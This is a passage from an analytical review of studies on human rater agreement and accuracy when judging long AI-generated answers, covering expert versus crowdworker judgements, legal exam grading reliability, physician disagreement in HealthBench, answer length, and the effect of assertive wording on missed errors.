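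The researchers then compared 50 of these paragraphs with 50 by crowdworkers who had rated answers for WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that answered questions using web pages. They noted which qualities each rater mentioned. Experts mentioned factuality 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Experts treated completeness as decisive 12 times and crowdworkers six times. Crowdworkers more often decided based on conciseness or specific detail. Both groups most often decided based on how easy the answer was to follow.

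In one of the examples, an answer about blood clots discussed blood thinners as if they broke clots down, and the expert objected that they can't. WebGPT's crowdworkers generally judged facts by checking whether the supplied documents supported a statement, which works only for statements the documents cover. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a rater has to know what belongs in an answer to notice that it is missing. On a question about baldness, the expert preferred the answer that gave two causes to the one that gave a single theory, but pointed out that both had left out genetics.

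The counts are weak evidence. The two groups judged different questions, so the experts may have seen more answers with factual problems. The experts also had to justify every choice, which was optional for WebGPT's crowdworkers, and they wrote paragraphs about three times as long, which left more room to mention any given issue. A rater who mentions factuality may also be wrong about the facts, and Xu and colleagues had no independent gold label for the experts' claims.

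*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) avoids the first of these problems by giving experts and lay users the same material. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 25 prompts in their own field. Ten lay users per field, recruited online, then judged the same pairs. The study reports how often each group agreed with GPT-4 acting as a judge, but not how often lay users agreed with experts. Lay users matched GPT-4's choice 80% of the time in both fields, compared with 64% for dietitians and 60% for psychologists.

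The two groups clearly did not vote identically, but the figures leave a wide range for how often they agreed. In dietetics, lay users disagreed with GPT-4 on 20% of judgements and experts on 36%. The two groups could therefore have agreed with each other on anywhere from 44% of judgements, if none of these disagreements coincided, to 84%, if all the lay disagreements coincided with expert ones. The upper end is higher than the 75% agreement among the dietitians themselves.

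The sample is also smaller than it looks. All the reported rates of agreement with GPT-4 on overall preference are multiples of 4%, which is what 25 prompts would produce if the researchers pooled each group's votes into one verdict per prompt. In that case, the gap between 80% and 64% is a difference of four prompts. Szymanski and colleagues report that the difference is highly significant, but it could only be that significant if they counted the ten raters' votes separately, and votes on the same prompt aren't independent.

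The experts' written reasons are more convincing. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the user a probable diagnosis based on a few nonspecific symptoms. A dietitian wanted an answer to warn someone with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. GPT-4's explanations often left out problems like these and repeated details from the answers. Lay users agreed with GPT-4 more than the experts did, so they may have missed these problems too, but the study doesn't report their reasons.

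So experts draw on knowledge that other raters lack, and it sometimes changes their verdict. Neither study measured how often non-experts miss a serious error. Measuring that would require showing both groups answers with known flaws, such as the code in which OpenAI's contractors planted bugs.

### Disagreement among experts

Xu and colleagues measured agreement between experts in four fields. Kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. They could not measure agreement in chemistry, law or technology, which had only one expert each.

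These samples are too small to rank the fields. Economics and physics each had two experts and 20 questions. If both labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.40 would mean 14 matching verdicts out of 20, and 0.50 would mean 15. History is some evidence against the idea that harder material always brings more disagreement, because it had the longest and most complex questions. But GPT-3 also did worst in history, where experts preferred the human answer about three quarters of the time, and raters agree more easily when one side is usually better.

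Xu and colleagues argue that experts can disagree even when each has evaluated the answers properly. A long answer can be accurate, complete, readable and well supported to different degrees, and the question doesn't specify how much each quality should count. The researchers think it futile to ask for a single overall verdict, and recommend that raters judge qualities such as factuality and completeness separately.

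The argument doesn't show how many of the experts' disagreements came from different priorities and how many from one expert missing an error. Separate factuality ratings would help, because someone could then check the facts in each dispute.

### Preferences between research reports

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons between long reports that AI systems had written after searching the web. Three raters from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair. Each chose the report they preferred overall, considering its usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the request.

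Two raters chose the same report 71.4% of the time, for a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. All three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would give. The study also breaks kappa down by topic. Since the two labels were about equally common overall, kappa can be turned back into an approximate percentage:

| Topic | Kappa | Approximate raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
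| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

Technical subject matter did not lower agreement here. Raters agreed somewhat more about law and science than about daily life and the arts, which Lv and colleagues attribute to law and science being easier to verify. NVIDIA's dataset also showed no drop for code or science, but it had been filtered, whereas Lv and colleagues report agreement over all their comparisons.

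Before anyone voted, however, human reviewers and a language model removed reports with evident factual errors or disorganised citations, and kept the best two for each request. This filtering made the remaining pairs closer in quality, which probably lowered agreement across all topics. It also removed many flaws that knowledgeable raters might have caught and others missed. If such flaws are more common in technical reports, the filtering would have hidden a decline in agreement.

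Calling these raters experts is also a problem because Lv and colleagues rotated them across requests to reduce individual bias, so the people who compared two reports on regulation need not have been lawyers. The results suggest that technical topics don't make well-educated readers disagree more, but they can't establish this for specialists, who might notice different things.

Lv and colleagues also treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these preferences. Their own model, which writes scoring criteria and ranks reports by them, picked the preferred report 65.68% of the time, and they conclude that most of the gap between that score and 100% comes from ambiguous pairs. The bound looks too low because models are scored against the majority vote of three raters, which is less noisy than any one rater's choice. If one report in each pair is really better and raters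 err independently, 71.4% agreement implies that each rater is right about 83% of the time and the majority about 92%, so a model that always chose the better report would match the majority on about 92% of pairs. This calculation fails if many pairs have no better report, but in that case the majority vote is not a standard of correctness either.

### Law exams and the reliability of panels

Law has a much longer record of experts disagreeing about written answers. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal writing, starts with a 1968 study in which Stephen Klein and Frederick Hart had 17 American law professors grade the same exam essays without a scoring guide. The reliability was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17.

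Reliability here means the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the essays on which the graders agree. The rest comes from the individual grader, who may be strict, tired or fond of a particular argument. A reliability of 0.58 means that 58% of the variation in one professor's grades is shared and 42% is individual. Averaging several professors' grades leaves the shared part unchanged, but the individual parts partly cancel. If the individual parts are independent, averaging *k* grades divides their variance by *k*.

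This gives the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of tests. If *r* is the reliability of one grader, then

reliability of the average of *k* graders = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For 17 professors, the top is 17 × 0.58 = 9.86 and the bottom is 1 + 16 × 0.58 = 10.28. Dividing them gives 0.96, the figure for the whole panel. The formula also shows how quickly a smaller panel would improve on a single professor:

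| Number of graders | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.91 |
| 17 | 0.96 |

Individual experts can therefore agree poorly even when their panel's average score is very stable. Most of the improvement in that average's reliability comes from the first few extra graders.

But a stable average can still be wrong. The formula counts everything the graders have in common as shared variation, including their common mistakes. Nagl cites research showing that grades rise with legible handwriting. Suppose that 10 of the 58 percentage points of shared variation came from neat handwriting and the other 48 from the quality of the legal argument, and that the two were unrelated. The panel's reliability would still be 0.96, but legal quality would account for only 79% of the variation in its average grades. Even with an infinitely large panel, that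 share would reach only 83%, because every added professor would like neat handwriting too.

Raters of model answers don't see handwriting, but any feature that appeals to all of them for the wrong reason causes the same problem. Nagl mentions that legal jargon also influences grades, and language models produce it fluently. The formula also assumes that graders work independently, but those who grade second tend to move towards the first grader's mark when they can see it.

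Later studies have found reliability similar to that of the professors. In a German study, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 mock-exam scripts, using a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. On the 18-point German scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. Nagl also collects figures from studies that used lawyers' judgements to check automatic graders:

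| Answers | What the graders decided | Agreement between graders |
|---|---|---|
| German case solutions, a third of them by models | Score | Intraclass correlation 0.63 |
| Swiss law exams, answered by models | Score | Weighted kappa 0.49 |
| US legal research, answered by models | Whether each criterion was met | Kappa 0.64 |
| Thai bar exam essays, by people and models | Score | Krippendorff's alpha 0.36 |

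The German intraclass correlation of 0.63 is the same kind of measure as the 0.58 that Klein and Hart found among professors almost sixty years earlier, and the two results are very close. The other measures aren't interchangeable with it, and most of the samples are small, so we can't tell from the table whether lawyers agree less about answers from models than about answers from students.

The Thai study has the lowest figure, partly because the examination rules didn't settle every grading question. Alpha among the three examiners was 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit, but where it was silent they could interpret it in more than one way, and a minority reading was defensible. Averaging the panel's scores would have treated that reading as noise. None of the 26 language models in the study reproduced it, and 22 scored in or near the majority reading.

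German courts have had to rule on such cases. According to Nagl, examiners there may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued for it consistently with weighty reasons, even if it departs from the model solution. Two examiners may still give it different marks, because each sets their own standards for a task, provided they apply them equally to every script. This is close to Xu and colleagues' position, but the courts usefully add a check on whether an examiner marked a defensible answer wrong, which separates an error from a permissible difference in standards.

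Lawyers can also be accurate when answers clearly differ in quality. For JudgmentBench, researchers prompted a model to write answers to 30 tasks at three levels of quality, and practising attorneys judged them. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, their ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended one, but when they scored answers against a rubric, the correlation was only 0.15. Nagl warns that the levels changed every aspect of an answer at once and that nobody had validated the rubrics, so the gap between the methods may be smaller on ordinary answers. Still, the pairwise correlation could not have been so high if experts' preferences were mostly idiosyncratic.

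### Physicians and missing information

The largest published set of expert judgements discussed here comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for testing models. Physicians read a conversation and a model's answer, then decided whether the answer met a given criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these decisions, made by 186 physicians, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

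Nearly every case had exactly two physicians, so a pair agreed about 78% of the time. But physicians marked criteria as met in 77% of decisions, and two physicians marking at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa was therefore a little under 0.4, similar to that for the research reports. HealthBench reports a lower range for physicians' agreement, 55% to 75%. It may have used a measure that gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the common "met" ones, since physicians' scores on one such measure, macro F1, ran from 0.57 to 0.73.

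Physicians' leniency and the medical specialty of the case explain little of this disagreement. Differences in leniency accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and when Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the rate of splits fell by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians split on 20.8% of cases in family medicine and 24.1% in emergency medicine, and no two of the 26 specialties differed significantly. Physicians disagreed no less often on cases in their own specialty, but the researchers consider this test too weak to rule out an effect because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged.

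Disagreement did depend on whether the conversation contained enough information. In a separate group process, physicians had sorted some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty in them. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where medicine has no settled answer. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant facts.

This result is surprising if one expects experts to disagree most where the science is hardest. A plausible explanation is that physicians fill in missing details differently. If a user asks about a headache without giving an age or medical history, one physician may picture a healthy young adult and accept a reassuring answer, while another pictures someone at risk and wants the model to ask more questions, without either being wrong about medicine. Physicians split most often on criteria about whether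 the model sought more context (30.0%) and least often on criteria about whether it expressed suitable uncertainty (19.2%), which is consistent with this explanation. However, the kinds of prompt and the kinds of criterion may overlap, which would make it hard to tell which causes the disagreement.

More complete prompts would probably remove only a small part of the disagreement among physicians. The classification of prompts explained about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split, and most of the remainder has no known cause. Some of it may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, but HealthBench has no data on this because no physician judged a case twice. When researchers tested this in pathology, pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians judge chatbot answers nearly as inconsistently,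 a good share of the splits would have occurred even between two identical physicians.

HealthBench has no gold label other than the physicians' own verdicts, so none of these figures measures accuracy. Its low rate of disagreement on unsettled medical questions might mean that physicians share a professional convention about what to say in such cases, whether or not it is well founded.

### Comparing professional work

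*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, including legal, financial and engineering work. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average and result in documents, spreadsheets, slides and similar files. Experts from the relevant occupation compared the files without being told who or what had made them, and spent more than an hour on each comparison. They agreed with one another 71% of the time.

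GDPval's 71% agreement is below the roughly 80% that raters reach on everyday prompts, even though its raters had relevant experience and plenty of time. But the 80% excludes ties, which GDPval allowed, so whether 71% is a decline depends on how the study treated ties in its agreement measure. The comparisons were also close, with experts rating the best model's work as good as or better than the human professional's in 47.6% of them. Graders often considered structure, style, format and appearance as well as correctness. GDPval is therefore good evidence that expertise and an hour's reading don't eliminate disagreement, but not that professional work causes it.

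The form of the question can affect agreement more than the profession does. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts scored packages of instructions that equip AI agents for medical research, without first agreeing on examples of what different scores should mean. Their scores differed by 13.8 points on average, with an intraclass correlation of only 0.300. In *MKA* (2026), human raters gave pass-or-fail verdicts on individual criteria for professional tasks and agreed 99.8% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.996. About 30% of the verdicts were fails, so the high agreement did not come from passing everything.

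An expert has much less to consider when checking whether a spreadsheet contains a required total than when choosing which of two spreadsheets a client should receive. The near-perfect agreement in *MKA* does not show whether its criteria cover what a good professional would care about.

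## Why are long answers harder to judge?

A rater who compares two research reports may face a hundred factual claims in each. She must also consider whether the citations support them, whether anything important is missing and whether each report is easy to follow. She then has to give a single verdict, often in less time than she would need to check every claim.

### Checking only some of the claims

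An invented example shows how limited time can affect accuracy and agreement. Suppose an answer contains *n* claims, where *n* is at least ten, and exactly one is false. A rater has time to check ten claims, which she picks at random. She always recognises the false claim if she checks it, and she accepts the answer if she finds nothing wrong. She therefore finds the false claim with probability p = 10/*n*. If a second rater independently does the same, their verdicts match with probability p² + (1 − p)², as for any two raters who err independently and are each right with probability p.

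| Claims in the answer | Chance that each rater finds the false claim | Chance that the two raters agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 100 | 10% | 82% |

Raters become less accurate as an answer gets longer. Their agreement also falls at first, but it rises again once each rater has less than a 50% chance of finding the error, because both increasingly accept the same wrong answer. As the answer grows from 20 to 100 claims, agreement rises from 50% to 82%, while the false positive rate rises from 50% to 90%.

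Kappa is a better warning sign if some of the answers are sound. Suppose half contain no false claims, so raters always accept them correctly. Lengthening the answers from 20 claims to 100 then raises raw agreement from 75% to 91%, but lowers rater accuracy from 75% to 55% and kappa from 0.33 to 0.05.

The example assumes that longer answers don't contain more errors. If one claim in 20 is false instead, an answer with 100 claims has five false ones, and a rater who checks ten claims has a 42% chance of finding at least one error, compared with 50% for the shorter answer. But on average she finds only a tenth of the errors instead of half. Real raters also don't choose claims at random. An expert may check the most suspicious ones first, which raises accuracy. Two hurried raters may both read only the opening, and then they agree every time, whether or not they catch the error.

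In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) measured how checking only part of a text affects rater agreement, using summaries of about 200 words. Three freelancers marked each clause of a summary as faithful to the source document or not, and the summary's score was the share of faithful clauses. The researchers then recalculated the scores as if each freelancer had judged only a random half of the clauses. The ranking of the summaries stayed much the same, but the spread between the freelancers' scores grew by 30% to 40%. Since both calculations used the same summaries and judgements, the extra disagreement came entirely from each freelancer covering fewer clauses, and not the same ones as the others. Krishna and colleagues warn that partial checking may miss problems in summaries with very few errors, unlike those in their study, which had many.

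### Raters who skim

In *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), several raters said they had sometimes skimmed especially long answers and relied on rules of thumb. The raters were six graduate students who compared pairs of coding answers to check the verdicts of language-model judges. Each student made 12 comparisons in about an hour. For every pair, they chose the answer that better suited a particular user, either a beginner or an advanced developer, and rated the answers on seven qualities.

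On ordinary benchmark prompts, pairs of students agreed on the overall choice 94.4% of the time, based on 35 matched pairs of judgements. On prompts that the researchers had rewritten to suit the user, which were longer and tended to produce longer answers, agreement was only 40.0%, with a kappa of −0.17, based on 24 pairs. The second sample is effectively even smaller, because all six students judged two of the prompts, apparently one of each kind. Six people form 15 pairs, so one rewritten prompt would account for 15 of the 24.

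Length was also not the only difference, because the rewritten prompts made technical requests that some students did not fully understand. Those students struggled to say whether an answer had met the requests. Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The students' accounts of skimming are more useful than the 40% figure, especially since the researchers had already excluded overly long answers. The study provides no evidence about accuracy, because the instructions told students not to judge whether the code was correct.

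### Experts reading research reports

Raters in a study at the Allen Institute for AI had much more time. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) examined ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of real users' questions about computer science. AI systems answer with reports that cite research papers, and a language model scores the reports. To compare these scores with human judgement, the researchers hired five experts, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics.

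For each of 200 questions, experts read reports by three of six systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals for overall quality, with ties allowed. This took 45 to 50 minutes. Two experts ranked each set of reports, and the researchers split every ranking into three pairwise preferences, which gave 600 pairs. The two experts agreed on 55.0% of the pairs.

The 55% agreement rate is low partly because a pair counts as a disagreement whenever only one expert called a tie. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if such pairs get half credit, but that cannot be correct as stated. Even if all of the other 45% of pairs were of this kind, half credit would raise agreement to only 77.5%. The 82.9% figure would make sense if the researchers gave these pairs full credit or left them out, in which case half credit would produce about 70%. On either reading, the experts chose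 opposite winners in only 11% to 17% of pairs, so most of their disagreements were about whether one report was better at all.

On MT-Bench, which uses much shorter answers to general questions, raters agreed on 63% to 67% of votes, counting ties. Agreement on research reports was lower, at 55%, which is consistent with the mechanism, but the two studies also differ in subjects, raters and systems.

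Even these experts could not have checked everything. Fifty minutes for three reports leaves less than 17 minutes for each. Freelancers timed by Krishna and colleagues took a median of 41 seconds to check a single clause of a summary against a story. At that pace, an expert who did nothing else could check about 24 claims per report, and following a citation to a research paper probably takes longer.

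Hwang and colleagues also ran a more detailed version of the task that took about 90 minutes. Experts flagged irrelevant passages, rated how well each report covered what they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight claims they considered central. The scoring model had picked its own claims to check, and Hwang and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement between the model and the experts to this mismatch. They therefore asked 15 other researchers to judge 80 claims that the model had also judged. These researchers and the model agreed 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on whether a given citation did.

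In the detailed task, experts and the model agreed only 50% to 63% of the time on which report had better citations. Some of the improvement may come from the simpler task, since judging one claim is different from comparing two reports. But the improvement is also consistent with the idea that judges of a long report disagree partly because they examine different parts of it.

### Weighing several qualities

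Xu and colleagues argue that two raters who check all the same claims may still weigh an answer's qualities differently. The problem is smaller for a one-sentence answer, which has no structure and probably no citations to consider.

Experts in the detailed task rated separate qualities before choosing an overall winner, so Hwang and colleagues could compare each expert's choices with that expert's own ratings. The experts weighted the qualities differently. One, pseudonym FancyFox, tended to prefer reports that had scored well on relevance and coverage. Another, WoolyCat, gave substantially more weight to whether citations supported the claims, along with relevance. These two could agree on every rating for a pair of reports and still prefer different ones, without either making a mistake.

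Each expert supplied only 15 to 30 such pairs, so the individual profiles are rough. Hwang and colleagues conclude that much of the variation in preferences comes from the experts' own notions of quality. This is plausible, but the reports have no gold label, so some of the variation could equally come from errors the experts missed.

When experts who knew roughly the right field rated coverage separately, their ratings matched the model's verdict on which report covered more 58.3% of the time. Their overall preferences matched that verdict only 25.0% of the time. An overall preference may therefore be a poor guide to how complete a rater thinks a report is.

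### Near-experts and deep experts

The detailed task also tested whether experts judge differently when they know a topic more closely. The four computer scientists served as "near-experts", choosing existing questions in or near their fields. All five people served as "deep experts", writing questions about topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research, and judging the resulting reports. Near-experts' overall preferences matched the scoring model's on 65.0% of pairs, compared with 57.3% for deep experts.

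Hwang and colleagues infer that the model can estimate how a general researcher would judge a report but can't reproduce a specialist's judgement. The evidence for this is thin, because the samples had only 60 and 75 pairs, the two groups judged different questions, and the researchers had to replace one of the systems between the two rounds. The difference was also reversed for judgements of which report was more relevant to the question, where the model agreed with near-experts 43.3% of the time and with deep experts 54.7% of the time. Only one expert judged each question, so the study doesn't show whether specialists agree with one another more or less than generalists do.

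In a follow-up, experts reviewed 151 cases in which they had disagreed with the model about a passage's relevance, and saw the model's reasoning where it was available. Near-experts and deep experts each kept their original answer about 15% to 17% of the time. In the remaining cases, near-experts more often switched to the model's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. Nobody established which answers were correct, so the near-experts may have been learning from the model or just deferring to it.

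### Answers of similar quality

Hwang and colleagues could also measure how closeness in quality affects agreement, because some of their six systems were much better than others. They recalculated agreement for the top systems in the experts' ranking, which were close in quality, and for systems spread across the ranking.

| Systems included | Close in quality | Far apart in quality |
|---|---|---|
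| Two | 55.3% | 73.1% |
| Three | 57.0% | 64.1% |

The same experts read the same general kind of report throughout, yet agreement was 18 points higher for the two systems far apart than for the two at the top. This difference is larger than the gap between ScholarQA-CS2 and MT-Bench. Raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were also less likely to repeat their choice three days later if they had first called the difference slight.

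The 18-point gap is approximate, because the two-system figures rest on only about 40 comparisons each if every pair of systems came up equally often. Hwang and colleagues also used the same experts' rankings to choose the distant systems, which probably exaggerates the gap. Systems end up far apart in the rankings partly because raters happened to agree about them. Raters also agree more often by chance when one system usually wins. Closeness in the rankings doesn't explain all the disagreement, since agreement across all six systems was 55.0%, no higher than for the top two.

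This makes it hard to interpret the agreement figures that Hwang and colleagues collected for similar benchmarks. OpenScholar covers scientific questions, ResearchQA takes its questions from survey articles in 75 fields, and DeepResearch Bench and DeepResearchGym cover general topics.

| Benchmark | Source of questions | Systems compared | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Real users | 6 | 55.0% |
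| OpenScholar | Written for the benchmark | 3 | 68% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Chosen by experts | 4 | 68.4% |
| ResearchQA | Generated from articles | 3 | 84% |
| DeepResearchGym | Real users | 7 | Cohen's kappa 0.87 |

Raters compared long answers in all five studies, but the agreement percentages range from 55% to 84%. The highest is above the roughly 80% that raters reach on everyday prompts when ties are excluded. DeepResearchGym compares the most systems, yet its kappa would correspond to about 93% raw agreement if raters used two labels equally often. The differences could come from the treatment of ties, the choice of systems, the raters or the questions. Hwang and colleagues attribute their low figure partly to counting ties strictly and partly to including several similar systems.

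Kappa doesn't always make such figures easier to compare. When raters in *MARCH* (2025) judged long answers to ambiguous questions, almost all of them answered "yes" on overall quality, so raw agreement was very high but kappa was relatively low, as in *PairPref*.

### Changing the length but not the content

To isolate the effect of length, researchers need to vary how much text a rater judges while keeping the material's difficulty and the gap in quality the same. Research on machine translation comes closest to doing this. Castilho (2020), in *On the Same Page?*, had professional translators judge news articles machine-translated from English into Brazilian Portuguese. One pair of translators judged the sentences of 32 articles individually, in random order, while another pair judged the same articles whole. The pairs then swapped formats for a second, comparable set of 32. The articles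 averaged 15 sentences, or about 330 words.

| What the translators judged | Pair 1, sentences | Pair 1, articles | Pair 2, sentences | Pair 2, articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the meaning survived | 47% | 25% | 63% | 44% |
| How fluent the translation was | 53% | 47% | 57% | 56% |
| Which of two translations was better | 59% | 47% | 53% | 56% |
| Whether it contained any error | 60% | 90% | 76% | 100% |

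Agreement about meaning fell by about 20 points for both pairs of translators when they gave one score to a whole article. This fits the mechanism well, since judging meaning requires comparing every sentence with the original. Agreement about fluency fell less, though when a fifth translator joined the first pair, it dropped from 63% for sentences to 50% for articles. When translators chose the better translation, raw agreement fell for one pair and rose slightly for the other, but kappa fell for both.

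Agreement about whether a text contained any error moved in the opposite direction, because nearly every article contained at least one. Each comparison used only 32 articles, so a single article changes the article percentages by about three points. The study also examined translations rather than answers to questions.

*DeepRepoQA* (2026) breaks down rater agreement on model answers by length, but it measures agreement between people and language models, not among people. A human panel and a model panel scored answers to questions about software projects. The correlation between their scores was 0.983 for answers under 100 words, 0.985 for answers of 100 to 300 words and 0.919 for longer ones. The drop is small, and the questions with longer answers may have been harder.

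Quality can also rise with length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the legal dataset in which a model wrote answers at three levels of quality, the better answers were generally longer. Attorneys preferred the better answers more often than chance would predict, and length was associated with about 66% of that advantage over chance. The attorneys may have liked length itself, or a thorough legal answer may just need more words.

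None of these studies separates the effect of length from the effects of both difficulty and closeness in quality for model answers. They support the narrower conclusion that a whole text is harder to score consistently than its parts when the score depends on checking content throughout.

### Judging an answer in smaller pieces

If raters struggle to combine many checks into a single verdict, researchers can ask for each check separately and combine the results. Krishna and colleagues tested this on 120 summaries by comparing scores built from ratings of individual clauses with single scores that raters gave to whole summaries. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters averaged 7.8 points for the clause-based scores and 14.0 for the whole-summary scores. Of 44 earlier papers in which people judged long summaries, 37 collected verdicts on whole summaries and only six on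 smaller units.

Part of the reduction would occur even if the judgements were poor, because averaging many small judgements cancels out noise. A 200-word summary contains perhaps 20 clauses. Raters who tossed a coin for each clause would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 11 points (√(0.25/20) = 0.11), which is below 14.0. A smaller spread therefore doesn't prove that clause-by-clause raters judge better.

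A test with gold labels provides better evidence. The researchers planted errors, such as a wrong name or an added negation, in 50 clauses and left 50 others alone. Raters correctly classified 93% of the clauses, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. The formula relating accuracy to agreement would give a kappa of 0.74 if raters made mistakes independently, so the test shows little sign of shared errors. However, a wrong name is easier to detect than a subtle misinterpretation, and raters knew which clause to examine.

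Another approach is to have raters check answers for specific points. In *LFQA-E* (2024), ten annotators with relevant knowledge identified the key points in a reference answer and checked whether each long answer contained them. They began the main task only after reaching 90% consistency on a practice set, and their kappa on the main task was about 0.65. This matches the highest figure Xu and colleagues found in any field when they asked experts for overall preferences. But the training may explain some of the agreement, and raters who focus on the reference's key points could easily miss a false statement about something else.

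Separate questions don't always increase agreement. The students in the vibe-testing study agreed on 94.4% of overall choices for ordinary prompts but on only 54.5% of their verdicts about individual qualities. Leaving out ties raised the latter to 78.9%, so they often disagreed about whether the answers differed on a quality at all. "Is this clause in the source?" has a more definite answer than "Which response creates less cognitive load?", so the form of the question probably matters as much as the size of the piece. (Rubrics try to make such questions more definite.)

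Splitting a text can also hide errors that are visible only across several passages. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a news article in which a machine translated one festival's name in two different ways, although each sentence looked acceptable alone. Raters who judged whole documents for accuracy significantly preferred human translations to machine ones, whereas raters who saw single sentences in random order had no significant preference. Raters who judge a research report in pieces can similarly miss conflicting figures in its introduction and conclusion, or an important topic that is missing from the whole report.

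Krishna and colleagues also gave every clause equal weight, so a wrong drug dose would lower a summary's score only as much as a wrong publication date. They suggest weighting clauses by importance but expect raters to disagree about the weights, which would bring back some of the disagreement that splitting summaries into clauses had removed.

Raters can instead judge small pieces with the rest of the text in view. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (Grundkiewicz, Junczys-Dowmunt and colleagues, 2021) compared ratings from two years of an annual translation competition, each with a different screen layout. Raters who could see the whole document agreed more on its overall score, and their scores for individual segments matched their document scores better, but they took considerably longer.

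## Do non-experts favour confident or longer answers?

Raters who can't check every claim in an answer can still see how long it is and how confident it sounds. Whether relying on those features is a mistake depends on what they are judging. Suppose two answers explain how to descale a kettle, and the longer one adds a reminder to rinse it. A rater who prefers the longer answer because she wanted the reminder is expressing a preference, which can't be proved wrong with a gold label. But if she thinks its facts are more likely to be true because it is longer, fact-checking can show that she is mistaken. Votes on which answer is better mix these two kinds of judgement. Experiments that ask people to mark errors, or to estimate the chance that an answer is right, isolate the second.

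### Assertive wording and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied how confident models' answers sounded. They had five models, including Llama 2 and Falcon, summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For some outputs, they told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't know the topic, and for others to be authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions marked seven kinds of error, with advice to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then marked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The models are long obsolete, so the error rates don't describe current systems.

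| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures leave out refusals. As the tone became more assertive, crowdworkers marked fewer answers as wrong, while the researchers marked more. Crowdworkers marked cautious answers as wrong more than half as often as the researchers did, but assertive answers less than a tenth as often. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented something in the request.

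The researchers' percentages are consistent with samples of only about 50 to 60 answers per instruction (14 of 57 for assertive answers and 6 of 48 for cautious ones), so the apparently higher rate of true errors in assertive answers could be due to chance. But even if both kinds of answer had been wrong equally often, there would still be a case for a bias, because crowdworkers marked errors in the assertive ones less than a third as often as in the cautious ones.

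However, the instructions changed the answers' length as well as their tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues also asked for simple or complex language, but this made no significant difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers reported, so not every impressive style hides errors.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers served as their own experts. They knew what they were testing and could tell from an answer's tone which instruction had produced it, so they may have checked the assertive answers more closely. They concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased. They were also not obviously specialists in the subjects, which included how to make sloe gin, but they probably had more time than the crowdworkers. Crowdworkers earned 60 pence for each pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an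 hour, so a typical pair took them less than three minutes. The experiment therefore compares hurried readers with careful ones at least as much as it compares non-experts with experts.

### How well crowdworkers agreed about errors

In an earlier round with the same three kinds of task, Hosking and colleagues measured agreement between crowdworkers using Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that, unlike kappa, stays high when raters rarely use one of the labels. Agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals. The gap makes sense because finding a false statement takes more work than recognising a refusal.

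Even 0.64 may overstate how well the raters agreed. Suppose each rater marks just under 16% of answers as factually wrong, independently of the others. AC1 would then be 0.64, because raters would agree about the many answers that none of them marked, but kappa would be zero. Hosking and colleagues combined four ratings of each answer by majority, counting ties as half an error. Under the same assumption, this method would give an error rate of 6% to 7%, and the rate they report averages 6%. Their figures are therefore consistent with crowdworkers who rarely marked the same answers except by chance. This calculation is rough, since the agreement figure comes from a subsample.

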